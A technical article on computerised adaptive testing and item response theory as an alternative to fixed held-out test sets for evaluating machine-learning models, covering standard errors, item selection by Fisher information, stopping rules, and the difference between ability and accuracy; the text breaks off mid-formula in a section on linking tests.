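# Computerised adaptive testing as an alternative to fixed held-out test sets for machine-learning models

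## Fixed test sets and adaptive tests

Researchers usually compare machine-learning models by their average score on a fixed test set, a collection of questions or cases (items) that they keep out of training and give in full to every model. Models get most items either right or wrong, so a model that gets 800 of 1,000 items right has an accuracy of 0.8. In computerised adaptive testing (CAT), a program chooses each item based on the answers so far, so strong test takers soon get hard items and weak ones get easy items. The program then reports an estimated ability instead of a percentage. The method comes from exams for people, and Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing*, trace it from Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905, through the arrival of computers in the 1950s, to admission tests such as the GRE and the GMAT. Researchers have more recently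 tried it on chatbots, machine translation and other AI systems, and some of them propose replacing fixed test sets with it.

### The random split and its two jobs

A fixed test set usually comes from a random split, which divides one dataset into a part for training and a part for testing. According to *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, builders may do whatever they like with the training part, and the test part is used to rank the results. A benchmark is a published test set on which many groups compete, and it normally keeps the same split for as long as it is used. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, describe an ideal that is not followed in practice, in which the test set stays in a "vault" and is used only once, at the end, because anyone who picks the best of many models by their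 test scores has begun to fit the test set as well.

The split keeps the test items out of training, which matters because a model adapts to the data it learns from and tends to score better on it than on new data. The held-out items also serve as a sample. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, define the quantity of interest as the average loss over the population of cases the model will be used on, and held-out cases give a meaningful estimate of it only if they reasonably represent draws from that population.

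A random division both keeps the test items out of training and makes them a fair sample, so people seldom distinguish the two, but either can fail alone. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 short stretches of brain recording from 30 people. If the 600 are divided at random, stretches from the same person end up in both the training and test parts. The test part is a fair sample of the recordings, but the model has already learned from the people in it, so its score is a poor guide to how it will do on someone new. In the opposite case, the test set is secret but was not drawn at random. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme that, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, tests models on datasets that their developers cannot access and that researchers and domain experts contribute.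 Secrecy keeps the items out of training, but how well they represent any wider population depends on the contributors.

Adaptive testing changes only how test items are sampled. An adaptive test takes its items from an item bank, a large pool of items whose properties the testers already know. Training on the bank would inflate a model's estimated ability just as it would inflate its accuracy, so the bank needs the same protection as any test set. The test does not need a representative sample from the bank, because the program selects the items expected to be most informative about the particular model. This only partly replaces representative sampling, since someone still has to choose what goes into the bank. For example, a bank of primary-school arithmetic can only provide an estimate of ability at primary-school arithmetic, however the program selects the items.

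### The error in an average score

A random sample has one great convenience, which is that its error is easy to calculate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. For a model with accuracy p on n items, the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the observed score and the score over the whole population, is

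√(p(1 − p)/n)

At an accuracy of 0.8, the standard error is √(0.16/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, with 100 items and about 1.3 points with 1,000. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which is about 8 points for 100 items and 2.5 points for 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

Real benchmarks often break the formula's assumptions. One assumption is that items are independent. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points by the simple method and 1.34 after accounting for the grouping. The usual interval also relies on a large-sample approximation, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that it understates the uncertainty when there are fewer than a few hundred items. The 8 points above are therefore a little optimistic.

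NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact items in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar items. The standard error above applies to generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy on those 1,000 items has no sampling error if the model always gives the same answers. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence does not show which would do better on similar items from elsewhere.

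Comparisons between models are more precise than their individual scores suggest when the models answer the same items. Suppose two models both score about 0.8 on 1,000 items. If each model answered a separate random set of 1,000, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.8 percentage points. If they share the items, and their scores correlate at 0.5 from item to item, Miller's formula for paired differences reduces it to about 1.3, because an unusually hard set of items lowers both scores. Miller calls this reduction "free", and it is one of the less obvious advantages of a fixed test set.

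### The response matrix and item response theory

A model's average score doesn't show which items it got right. A response matrix records this for many models at once. In an example from *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), 100 language models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions, producing a table of ones and zeros with 100 rows and 1,000 columns. The average of a row is that model's accuracy. The columns show how the items differ. Some items are easy for nearly every model, some are too hard for all but the best, and a few are answered correctly more often by weak models than by strong ones.

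Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that turn such a table into numbers for both sides. Each gives the probability P that a test taker answers an item correctly. The simplest, the one-parameter or Rasch model, is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Both are on the same scale, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. The chance is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty, 0.73 when ability is one unit higher, and 0.88 when it is two units higher. All items have curves of the same shape, with the curves of harder items further to the right.

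The two-parameter model drops the assumption of a common shape:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The new parameter a is discrimination, which measures how steeply the chance of success rises around b. One unit of extra ability lifts that chance from 0.5 to 0.88 on an item with a = 2, but only to 0.62 on an item with a = 0.5, so a right answer on the second item is weak evidence of ability. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, found that many items with low discrimination had a wrong answer key.

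Multiple-choice items need one more correction, since even a hopeless test taker sometimes guesses right. The three-parameter model adds a floor:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The guessing parameter c is the chance of success at very low ability. With four options and blind guessing it would be about 0.25.

*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) plots the curve for an item with a = 2, b = 3 and c = 0.1. A model of ability 0 can only guess, and has a 10% chance of getting the item right. The chance is 21% at ability 2, 55% at 3, 89% at 4 and 98% at 5. Most of the change falls between 2 and 4, so testers learn almost nothing by running the item on a model well outside that range. At ability b, the chance of a correct answer is halfway between c and 1. It is therefore 50% only when c is zero, although Zhuang and colleagues, like many others,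 describe b as the ability at which a test taker has an even chance.

Testers estimate a, b and c from the response matrix of earlier models, a step called calibration. In one standard procedure, which Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe, the analyst starts with rough estimates of the models' abilities, such as the number of right answers, fits the item parameters to those, refits the abilities to the item parameters, and repeats both fits until the values settle. Hofmann and colleagues calibrated six benchmarks in the two-parameter form on the answers of 102 language models. As Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo stress, the estimates depend on the set of systems and the set of problems, and the same question may have a different difficulty with a different population of models.

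### Adaptive tests, fixed short tests and early stopping

Once the item bank is calibrated, an adaptive test alternates between choosing items and updating an estimate of the model's ability. A typical example is *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests language models on medical questions. Its program picks the first item at random. After each answer, it re-estimates the model's ability from all the answers so far, then picks the unused item with the highest Fisher information at that estimate, meaning the one whose answer should narrow the estimate most. The program stops when the test meets a preset stopping rule, which in the simplest version is a fixed number of items between 50 and 500. Hofmann and colleagues also fix the length. ATLAS, the system in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), instead stops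 once the uncertainty about ability falls below a threshold, so two models may receive different items and different numbers of them.

Other methods also reduce the number of items, and it is easy to credit CAT with their benefits. One is the fixed short test, a small subset of a benchmark that testers choose once and give unchanged to every model. They may choose it with a response matrix and an IRT model, as they would for an adaptive test, but the selection does not depend on the answers of the model being tested. Zhuang and colleagues cite a selection of 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of about 14,000, that gave accurate estimates of how language models perform on the full benchmark. The usual aim is score reconstruction, which means predicting a model's score on the full benchmark from its answers to the short test.

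Early stopping is an even simpler method, in which testers run the items in random order and stop once the result is clear enough for their purpose. The model's answers affect how many items it gets, but not which ones. The method doesn't require calibration or records of earlier models, and the items remain a random sample.

Stopping a test early requires statistical care, because someone who checks after every batch and stops at the first significant result is more likely to get one by chance. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) use a method from clinical trials. They fix the number of checks in advance and apply the same threshold at each one, strict enough to keep the overall rate of false alarms at the chosen level. On stored results for 206 vision-language models and about 14,400 items, they could estimate a model's score to within 2.5 points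 either way after a fifth of the items, and to within 1.5 points after about half. When they compared two models, stopping early usually saved at least 60% of the work if the scores were more than 2 points apart. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically went through the whole benchmark without a conclusive result.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, uses "adaptive evaluation" for both early stopping and adaptive item selection. Arviv and colleagues use the same term for their method. The difference between early stopping and adaptive item selection matters when interpreting the evidence. The survey cites findings that fewer than 20% of the items in MMLU and other widely used benchmarks are enough to give results close to those of the full set. If so, an adaptive test that matches the full benchmark with a tenth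 of the items mainly shows that the benchmark was too long. To show that fewer items were needed because they were chosen adaptively, the test has to outperform a random sample and a good fixed short test of the same size.

### What each method may lose

The first argument against fixed test sets is that they are inefficient. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a language model's ability rising over a training run and calculated which items of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, were most informative at each stage. The most informative items were very easy at the start and very hard at the end, with large changes in between. No single small set could have measured the model well at both ends, and in a set large enough to cover the whole range, most items have a predictable outcome for any given model. When most leading models score near the maximum, only a few items among hundreds still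 distinguish them.

Average accuracy on a fixed set gives a mislabelled item as much weight as a sound one. It can also hide differences between models, since two with the same accuracy may have failed quite different questions. Adaptive testing is one way to address these problems. Testers can also keep the fixed set, fit an IRT model to the answers, give less weight to items with low discrimination, and report ability.

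An adaptive test may lose some advantages of a fixed set. Two models that see different items no longer share the same sampling error from item selection, so paired comparison reduces error less or not at all, and better-chosen items have to make up for the loss. Ling and colleagues list other drawbacks. Different test paths make results harder to compare directly and to reproduce. The rounds must run one after another, because the program has to wait for one answer or batch before it can choose the next, whereas a fixed set can run all at once on as many machines as the tester has. The chosen items may also no longer represent the full benchmark.

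An adaptive test that keeps matching difficulty to ability pushes every model, good or bad, towards answering about half the questions correctly when guessing plays no part. The raw percentage is then almost meaningless, and comparisons between models depend entirely on the calibrated difficulties. If those difficulties came from older or weaker models and do not hold for the new one, the ability estimate can be wrong in ways that a plain average on a random sample cannot. Ling and colleagues note that when models change a good deal, methods built on past responses may lose their advantage and random sampling can remain competitive.

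The case for adaptive testing depends on how much a fixed set wastes or conceals in practice, and on how much of the remedy relies on assumptions that AI models may not satisfy. Statistical theory gives the expected saving if an IRT model is true. Exams for people provide a long record of adaptive tests in use, and studies of ranking stability show how often fixed test sets produce model rankings that do not last. For AI models, replay studies simulate an adaptive test using answers that models have already given to the full benchmark. Researchers have also compared adaptive tests with random samples and fixed short tests. Others have tested the measurement model itself by checking whether item difficulties stay the same from one group of AI models to another. One trial ran an adaptive test live on a working product.

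## How an adaptive test chooses items and when it stops

Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service developed much of the theory of adaptive testing. His *Some Test Theory for Tailored Testing* (1968) compared simple rules for choosing items and scoring answers in adaptive tests, which he called "tailored". If an IRT model holds, a little algebra shows how many items adaptive selection saves and when it saves almost none.

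### The information in one answer

Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log of the probability of the observed answer is y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P). In the two-parameter model P rises with ability at the rate aP(1 − P), so the slope of this log-probability works out as

a(y − P)

The slope measures how hard one answer pushes the ability estimate up or down. A right answer on an item where the test taker had only a 10% chance pushes it up by 0.9a, while a right answer on an item with a 90% chance pushes it up by 0.1a. At the true ability these pushes average zero. Their variance is the Fisher information:

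I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

The general form of this quantity is the squared slope of the response curve divided by P(1 − P). In *A Use of the Information Function in Tailored Testing*, Samejima takes this form from 1968 work by the statistician Allan Birnbaum.

The product P(1 − P) equals 1/4 − (P − 1/2)², so it is largest when P is one half. In the two-parameter model, this happens when difficulty equals ability, and the information is then a²/4. The information falls towards zero as the result becomes certain.

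The information from independent answers can be summed, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1/√(total information). Reaching a standard error of 0.3 therefore requires total information of about 1/0.3², or 11.1.

| Discrimination (a) | Distance between difficulty and ability | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 45 |
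| 1 | 2 | 0.105 | 106 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.045 | 246 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.000 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.071 | 158 |

In an adaptive test, as with an ordinary average, the standard error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of items. Halving it from 0.30 to 0.15 when a = 1 takes 178 perfectly matched items instead of 45. Good matching increases the information each item contributes.

Guessing lowers an item's maximum information and changes which difficulty is best. With a = 1 and a guessing parameter of 0.25, as on a four-option question, the best item is about 0.31 units easier than the test taker's ability, and its information is only 0.155. Reaching the same standard error then takes 72 items.

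The true ability is unknown, so the program calculates each item's information at its current estimate. In *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models*, Chang and Ying (2009) attribute the rule of giving the most informative item to Lord's *Applications of Item Response Theory To Practical Testing Problems* (1980). They proved that under this rule, for the Rasch model and a bank with an item at every difficulty, the estimate converges on the true ability as the test gets longer. Its variance approaches 4/n, the same as if the ability had been known from the start and all n items had matched it perfectly.

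The rule is less safe when items differ in discrimination. In the table, an item with a = 2 is four times as informative as one with a = 1 when both match the ability, but less informative when both are two units off. A program that uses its most discriminating items while the estimate is still rough may waste them. Chang and Ying construct an extreme case in which discrimination grows without limit and the estimate can get stuck below the true ability, even if every later answer is right. Real item banks have no such items, but the practical advice is still to use the less discriminating items first and keep the more discriminating ones for later.

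### Starting and updating the estimate

Many programs start from an ability of 0, usually the average of the models or people in the calibration data. ATLAS, the system described in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, does this and first gives the item whose difficulty is nearest to 0. A tester who already knows something about the test taker can start from a different value. Weiss (2011), in *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing*, considers a wrong starting value a minor problem because the test recovers quickly.

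After each answer the program has a choice of estimators. Maximum likelihood picks the ability that makes all the answers so far most probable, which is where the pushes cancel out:

Σ a(y − P) = 0

Bock and Mislevy, in *Adaptive EAP Estimation of Ability in a Microcomputer Environment*, credit Birnbaum with showing in 1958 that ability can be estimated from any set of items whose response curves share one scale. Comparing test takers who saw different items depends on this result. Maximum likelihood can fail at the start of a test, because if every answer so far is right, each one pushes the estimate upward and no finite ability solves the equation. Chang and Ying avoid this by raising the difficulty until the first wrong answer, or lowering it until the first right one. One program that Weiss describes jumps to the hardest item in the bank to provoke a wrong answer.

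The alternative is a prior, a distribution of plausible abilities that the program adopts before the first item. Combining it with the answers gives a posterior distribution. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the peak of the posterior, and the expected a posteriori (EAP) estimate is its mean. Both are finite after any set of answers. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the MAP estimate solves

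Σ a(y − P) − θ = 0

The prior pulls the ability estimate towards 0. It adds 1 unit of information, as much as four items with a = 1 whose difficulty equals the ability estimate. The uncertainty in the estimate is roughly 1/√(1 + total item information).

Suppose the bank has one item at every tenth of a unit of difficulty, all with a = 1. The first item has difficulty 0, and the model gets it right. The equation becomes 1 − P = θ, which gives θ of about 0.40, where P is 0.60. The program next picks the item at 0.4, and the model gets that right too. The model gets the third item, at 0.7, wrong.

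| Step | Item difficulty | Answer | New MAP estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.0 | right | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.4 | right | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.7 | wrong | 0.44 | 0.76 |

The fourth item would be the one at 0.5, since the program has already used 0.4. After these three answers, the EAP estimate is 0.45, almost the same as the MAP estimate. Maximum likelihood gives no estimate until the third answer, when it gives 1.07 with a standard error of 1.24. Most of the difference between this and the other two estimates comes from the prior, which still outweighs the three answers.

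The choice between MAP and EAP is largely practical. Bock and Mislevy recommend EAP because the program only has to add up stored values at a few dozen points on the ability scale, and because the mean is steadier than the peak early in a test. No estimator has a smaller mean squared error than EAP when averaged over the population that the prior describes. However, EAP estimates are biased towards the centre. In Bock and Mislevy's simulations, the bias was at most about 0.1 standard deviations for 95% of test takers once the uncertainty was down to 0.3, but it grew at the extremes. A short test would therefore tend to underrate a new AI model whose ability is well above that of every model in the calibration data.

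Weiss prints the full record of one 40-item test scored by maximum likelihood. After starting with very hard items, the program lowered its estimate from 2.77 after the fourth item to 0.36 after the eighth, then raised it to 1.34 by the eleventh. The estimate stayed between about 1.3 and 1.8 for the rest of the test. The standard error fell from 0.31 after 20 items to 0.22 after 40, almost exactly as the square-root law predicts for twice as many items.

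### When to stop

An adaptive test can stop after a fixed number of items, in which case precision varies between models, or at a target standard error, in which case the number of items varies. Testers normally combine a target with a minimum and maximum number of items, since a bank may run out of useful items before the test reaches the target. ATLAS allows between 30 and 500 items. The test in Weiss's record stopped at its maximum of 40 items before reaching its target standard error of 0.20.

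Bock and Mislevy simulated 500 tests with a guessing parameter of 0.2 and a target uncertainty of 0.3. About half finished within 24 items, 95% within 30, and all within 38. The reported item slope is 1, but with a = 1 in the formulas above, even a test with perfectly matched items would need about 60 of them. Their formula probably includes the factor of 1.7 that psychometricians often put in the exponent, which would make their slope of 1 equal to a = 1.7 here. Comparing test lengths across papers requires checking for this factor.

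If the tester only needs to know whether a test taker is above a cutoff, the test can stop once the whole error band around the ability estimate lies on one side of the cutoff. Samejima points out that test takers then need more items the closer they are to the cutoff, and that someone exactly at it would need infinitely many.

For AI models the question is more often which of several is best. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, stop when the program has confidently ordered every pair of neighbours in the ranking, or when the budget runs out, in which case the testers can report a tie. From the two ability estimates and their standard errors, the program calculates the probability that model i is better than model j:

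Φ((θᵢ − θⱼ) / √(SEᵢ² + SEⱼ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both standard errors are 0.3, the models have to be about 0.83 units apart for 95% confidence on a two-sided test. That is a large gap: where the weaker model has a 50% chance on an item, the stronger one has about 70%. For two models only 0.2 units apart, or 50% against 55% on such an item, each would need about 770 perfectly matched items with a = 1, or about 190 with a = 2. A test of 45 items can place a model on the scale, but it can't separate close competitors.

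### Restrictions on the choice of items

Most working programs don't simply take the most informative item. ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative, a method psychometricians call randomesque selection. In a large bank, the fifth-best item is nearly as informative as the best, so little information is lost. In exams for people, the method keeps the same few questions from reaching everyone. For AI models, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* justifies it as a way to avoid relying too heavily on one type of item when a model has specialised abilities.

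Adaptive selection can also unbalance a test's subject matter. If a mathematics benchmark is half algebra and half geometry but the algebra items discriminate better, unrestricted selection would produce a test made up mostly of algebra. A simple remedy is a quota for each subject, with the program choosing the most informative item from the subject furthest below its quota. The shadow-test approach, which *Multidimensional adaptive testing with constraints on test content* (2002) applies to tests of several abilities, can handle many requirements at once. Before each item, the program assembles a complete test that meets all the requirements and includes the items already given. It then gives one of the unused items in that test and assembles a new test after the answer. Every restriction makes the test somewhat less informative, since it sometimes rules out the best item.

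### Several abilities at once

If the items draw on more than one ability, a single number may describe a model badly. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, compare the Rasch model with a version in which each model has a list of abilities **θ** and each item a list of discriminations **α**, one for each ability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**α**·**θ** − β)))

Here β sets the item's overall difficulty. Information is now a matrix instead of a single number, with one row and one column for each ability, and each new item adds P(1 − P)**αα**ᵀ to the running total **M**. The program therefore needs a rule for deciding which matrix is best.

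D-optimality chooses the item that makes the determinant of the new total as large as possible, which shrinks the volume of the region in which the abilities probably lie. The determinant grows by a factor of 1 + P(1 − P)**α**ᵀ**M**⁻¹**α**, so the program only has to find the item with the highest value of

P(1 − P) **α**ᵀ**M**⁻¹**α**

Suppose a test has collected information of 8 about reasoning and 2 about recall, with nothing linking the two. One item depends only on reasoning and another only on recall, and both have a discrimination of 1 and a 50% chance of a right answer. The reasoning item scores 0.25/8, or 0.031, and the recall item scores 0.25/2, or 0.125. The program picks the recall item because the test has collected less information about recall. At the start **M** has no inverse, so a program usually begins with the information from a prior.

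A-optimality, the main alternative, minimises the sum of the error variances. Mulder and van der Linden (2009), in *Multidimensional Adaptive Testing with Optimal Design Criteria for Item Selection*, found that these two criteria gave the most accurate estimates when the tester wants to measure all the abilities. Stopping is more awkward because, as Paap and Braeken (2020) point out in *Increasing test efficiency in between-item multidimensional computerized adaptive testing*, programs usually select items for joint precision but stop only when each ability separately reaches a target. In the example above, if the bank had few good recall items, the program could keep adding reasoning items, which would raise the determinant without bringing the test closer to its end.

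### What the theory assumes

All these calculations treat the item parameters as known, but they are estimates. The selection rule selects items with high estimated discrimination, so it tends to pick items whose discrimination was overestimated in calibration. The true standard error is then larger than the reported one. *Multidimensional Bayesian adaptive testing* describes one remedy, which is to keep many plausible values for each item parameter from the calibration and use them throughout the test.

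Answers must also be independent once ability is accounted for. Suppose a 45-item test consists, in effect, of near-duplicate pairs, so that the second answer in each pair always repeats the first. The program would report a standard error of 0.3, but the true figure would be about 0.42. Zhuang and colleagues also assume that ability stays constant during the test, which is easier to defend for an AI model with fixed weights than for a person who gets tired.

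The standard error formula is a large-sample approximation, but it seems to hold for tests of moderate length. Samejima simulated 100 maximum likelihood estimates with a total information of 12.4, slightly more than is needed for a standard error of 0.3, and found that the errors followed a normal distribution fairly well.

Matching an item's difficulty to ability is optimal for the logistic response curves of the Rasch and two-parameter models. However, Bickel, Buyske and colleagues (2001) showed in *On Maximizing Item Information and Matching Difficulty with Ability* that for some other symmetric curves, the matched item is not the most informative one.

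Finally, the bank must contain items whose difficulty matches the ability of the models being tested. Weiss (1982) concludes in *Improving measurement quality and efficiency with adaptive theory* that adaptive tests can measure equally precisely at all ability levels, "given an adequately designed item pool". If the hardest item in a bank is three units below a strong model's ability, any selection rule will need at least the 246 items shown in the first table.

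### How large the saving is, and where it disappears

How many items an adaptive test saves depends on the fixed test it replaces. Take a fixed test with difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 3 and a model of ability 0. With a = 1, the average information per item is 0.151, so the fixed test needs 74 items for a standard error of 0.3. An adaptive test whose items all match the model's ability needs 45, a saving of about 40%. For a model of ability 2, the fixed test needs 93. With a = 2 and an ability of 0, the fixed test needs 34 items and the adaptive test 12, a saving of about 65%. The saving grows as the items discriminate more sharply and as the fixed test's difficulties spread more widely. An early simulation gave a similar result. *A Broad-Range Tailored Test of Verbal Ability* (Lord, 1975) reported that a 25-item tailored test covering levels from fifth grade to graduate school was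 at least as good as a comparable conventional test of 50 items.

These figures assume plenty of items at every level. The next table changes only the size of the bank, keeping a = 1, an ability of 0 and the same even spread of difficulties. It also assumes the ability is known from the start, so a real adaptive test would need a few more items.

| Items in the bank | Most informative items needed | Evenly spread or random items needed |
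|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | 74 |
| 100 | 54 | 74 |
| 80 | 64 | 74 |
| 60 | target out of reach | target out of reach |

With a bank of 80 items, the adaptive test soon uses up the well-matched ones and has to choose items almost as poorly matched as those it was meant to avoid. With a bank of 60, even giving every item only lowers the standard error to 0.33. Large banks have the same problem when the test uses most of their items, because two tests that both use nearly every item are nearly the same. She and Lin saw this on a benchmark of 519 questions, where their best adaptive method's lead over random sampling narrowed as the test used more questions.

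Adaptation also gains little when the test takers are close together in ability. Lord (1952), in *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test*, showed that, near any one level of ability, items that all suit that level separate test takers better than equally discriminating items of mixed difficulty. Such a "peaked" test can be fixed in advance. If the models under test are all within half a unit of its difficulty and a = 1, it needs at most 48 items, compared with 45 under perfect matching. With a = 2, it needs at most 15, compared with 12.

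*A Theoretical Study of the Measurement Effectiveness of Flexilevel Tests* (Lord, 1971) examined a simple early design in which a right answer leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one. This design measured people in the middle of the ability range worse than a peaked test did, and people at the extremes better. Weiss ran simulations with 50-item tests to compare a peaked fixed test with a full adaptive test. For test takers at the level where the fixed test was peaked, its scores were unbiased and about as precise as the adaptive test's. For those 1.8 units higher, the fixed test's standard error was roughly four times as large and it overestimated ability by half a unit on average, while the adaptive test remained essentially unbiased. A tester who compares a few leading models of similar strength is in the first situation, and one who follows a model throughout its training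 is in the second.

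## What each kind of test estimates

The savings worked out above apply to measuring ability and do not carry over directly to estimating an average score, because ability and accuracy are different quantities.

A tester who draws items from a bank at random and averages the results gets an estimate of the model's accuracy on the whole bank. The estimate is correct on average whatever the pattern of the model's failures, even if the model fails easy items and passes hard ones or fails everything on one topic, because only the tester's draw is random. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) likewise treat the results on a benchmark as fixed but unknown, since benchmark builders often include adversarial and edge cases that need not represent any wider population of questions. Making a claim about a wider population also requires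 assuming that the items in the bank represent it, but requires no assumption about how models fail.

Ability is defined only within an IRT model, and its units come from the calibration data. An ability of 1.6 usually means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the machine-learning models used for calibration, so the same model would get a lower ability estimate if the testers had calibrated on stronger ones.

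### Equal accuracy, different ability

Suppose four models answer the same six items.

| Item | Difficulty (b) | Discrimination (a) | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | right | right | right | right |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
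| 6 | 1 | 0.5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

Each model gets four items right, an accuracy of 67%. Their maximum likelihood abilities depend on which IRT model the tester chooses:

| IRT model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch (every a = 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Two-parameter | 1.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −0.12 |
| Three-parameter, c = 0.25 | 1.38 | 0.45 | −1.62 | −0.37 |

When all the models being tested take the same items, Rasch ability ranks them by the number of right answers, so estimating it doesn't change the ranking. Two-parameter ability ranks them by the sum of the discriminations of the items they answered correctly, which is 6.5 for A, 5 for B and C, and 3.5 for D. Difficulty plays no part in that sum, although ability is often explained as extra credit for hard items. C therefore ties with B, even though C failed an easy item and passed a hard one. The three-parameter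 model allows for lucky guesses on hard items, so C's right answer to item 5 counts for little and C drops to last place.

Six items are far too few to establish any of these gaps, because the standard errors in the two-parameter row are between 0.7 and 1.0. On a benchmark with thousands of items, the choice of formula can matter more than sampling error. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, which uses the three-parameter model, ranked more than 3,000 language models by accuracy and by ability and found that 23% to 31% of them moved by more than ten places. Ten places is about a third of a percent of the list, and a tiny change in score can move a model that far in the middle of the ranking, where many models have similar scores. The comparison also doesn't show which ranking is better.

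The percentage of right answers on an adaptive test is an even worse guide. In a bank of items with a = 1, no guessing and difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 3, a model of ability 2 would get about 78% of all the items right, and a model of ability −1 about 35%. On an adaptive test drawn from that bank, both would score about 50%.

### The case for ability and the reply

Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* that ability is the better quantity to estimate. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 85.7% on MedQA, a medical test, and they ask whether the remaining 14.3% reflects gaps in the model, momentary lapses or bad items. An average score cannot distinguish these causes, but IRT can at least flag suspicious items. One reading question they cite asks why demand for rentals fell, and its answer key is that demand for higher-quality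 housing rose. The question had negative discrimination, meaning that stronger models were less likely to choose the keyed answer.

Another argument for estimating ability is that the estimates can be compared across tests. If a medical system scores 20% on one benchmark and 99% on another, neither number describes its medical skill, but both results could be placed on a common scale. Each ability estimate also comes with a distribution of plausible values, which shows how uncertain it is.

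The last argument is weak, since accuracy on a random sample has a standard error too. Zhuang and colleagues also call accuracy unstable on random subsets. This is true of small subsets, but the size of the instability is known. Their points about bad items and comparability are stronger. Both depend on what they call "universal laws" in AI systems, the idea that shared architectures and training methods make models' performance regular enough to predict. They accept that researchers still have to find out whether human testing methods fully apply to AI.

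Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that using item response theory to reduce the number of test items also changes what the test measures. They say researchers who do this adopt a different theory of what it means to be capable, often without telling the reader. They say accuracy is not neutral either, because it rests on classical test theory, an older model in which an observed score is a true score plus random error and every item is equally informative.

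The average score on a random sample of items estimates the average over the population they were drawn from without any theory, but reading that average as a measure of capability requires one. For example, if each item has a single wording, the average estimates performance on those wordings. Jo and Wilson note that language models react systematically to phrasing and that one team usually writes all the phrasings in a benchmark, so the errors may not cancel out.

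To show that the theory matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven open language models on eight tasks, with several rewordings of every question. Accuracy and IRT ability mostly ranked the models the same way, and the adaptive IRT test used fewer items and separated some models that accuracy could not. However, one Qwen model had the same accuracy at choosing words from a category and at detecting sarcasm, but a lower IRT ability on the sarcasm task. Jo and Wilson attribute this to harder questions in the word-choice task. That explanation holds only if the difficulties of both tasks are on one scale.

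They also fitted two statistical models that break capability into separate skills. From the same answers, one gave much higher scores for social reasoning than the other because it included an extra skill, world knowledge, that could explain failures on film recommendations and causal judgements. Seven models are a small sample, but the agreement in rankings is reassuring for anyone who only wants to rank models on one task. The differences appear when people compare scores across tasks or treat them as measurements of named skills.

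### Which quantity a user needs

A hospital that wants to screen patients for a rare disease needs to know how many cases a model would miss and how many false alarms it would raise among its own patients. The hospital can estimate both by testing the model on a random sample of those patients. It could estimate them from an adaptive test's ability score, such as 1.2, only if it also knew the difficulty of its own cases on the same scale. Adaptive selection would also avoid cases that nearly every model fails, because their results are predictable, even though those patients count as much as any others.

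Low discrimination poses a similar problem. An item may discriminate poorly because its answer key is wrong, in which case removing it improves the estimates of both accuracy and ability. It may also be a sound question about something the other items barely test, in which case giving it less weight changes what the test covers. The response matrix alone is not always enough to distinguish these cases.

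Product teams are usually in the same position as the hospital. She and Lin studied an analytics agent, a program that uses a language model and data tools to answer questions, on a benchmark written by the company's own analysts. Its developers wanted to know the pass rate on that benchmark, so She and Lin judged every shortcut by how close its estimate came to that rate.

The balance changes for someone who follows progress over many years. Models eventually score near the maximum on any fixed benchmark, and its successor has different items, so the accuracies do not form one series. IRT offers a way to join them, called linking. If two tests share some items or some test takers, the analyst can find the stretch and shift,

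θ_new = Aθ_old + B,

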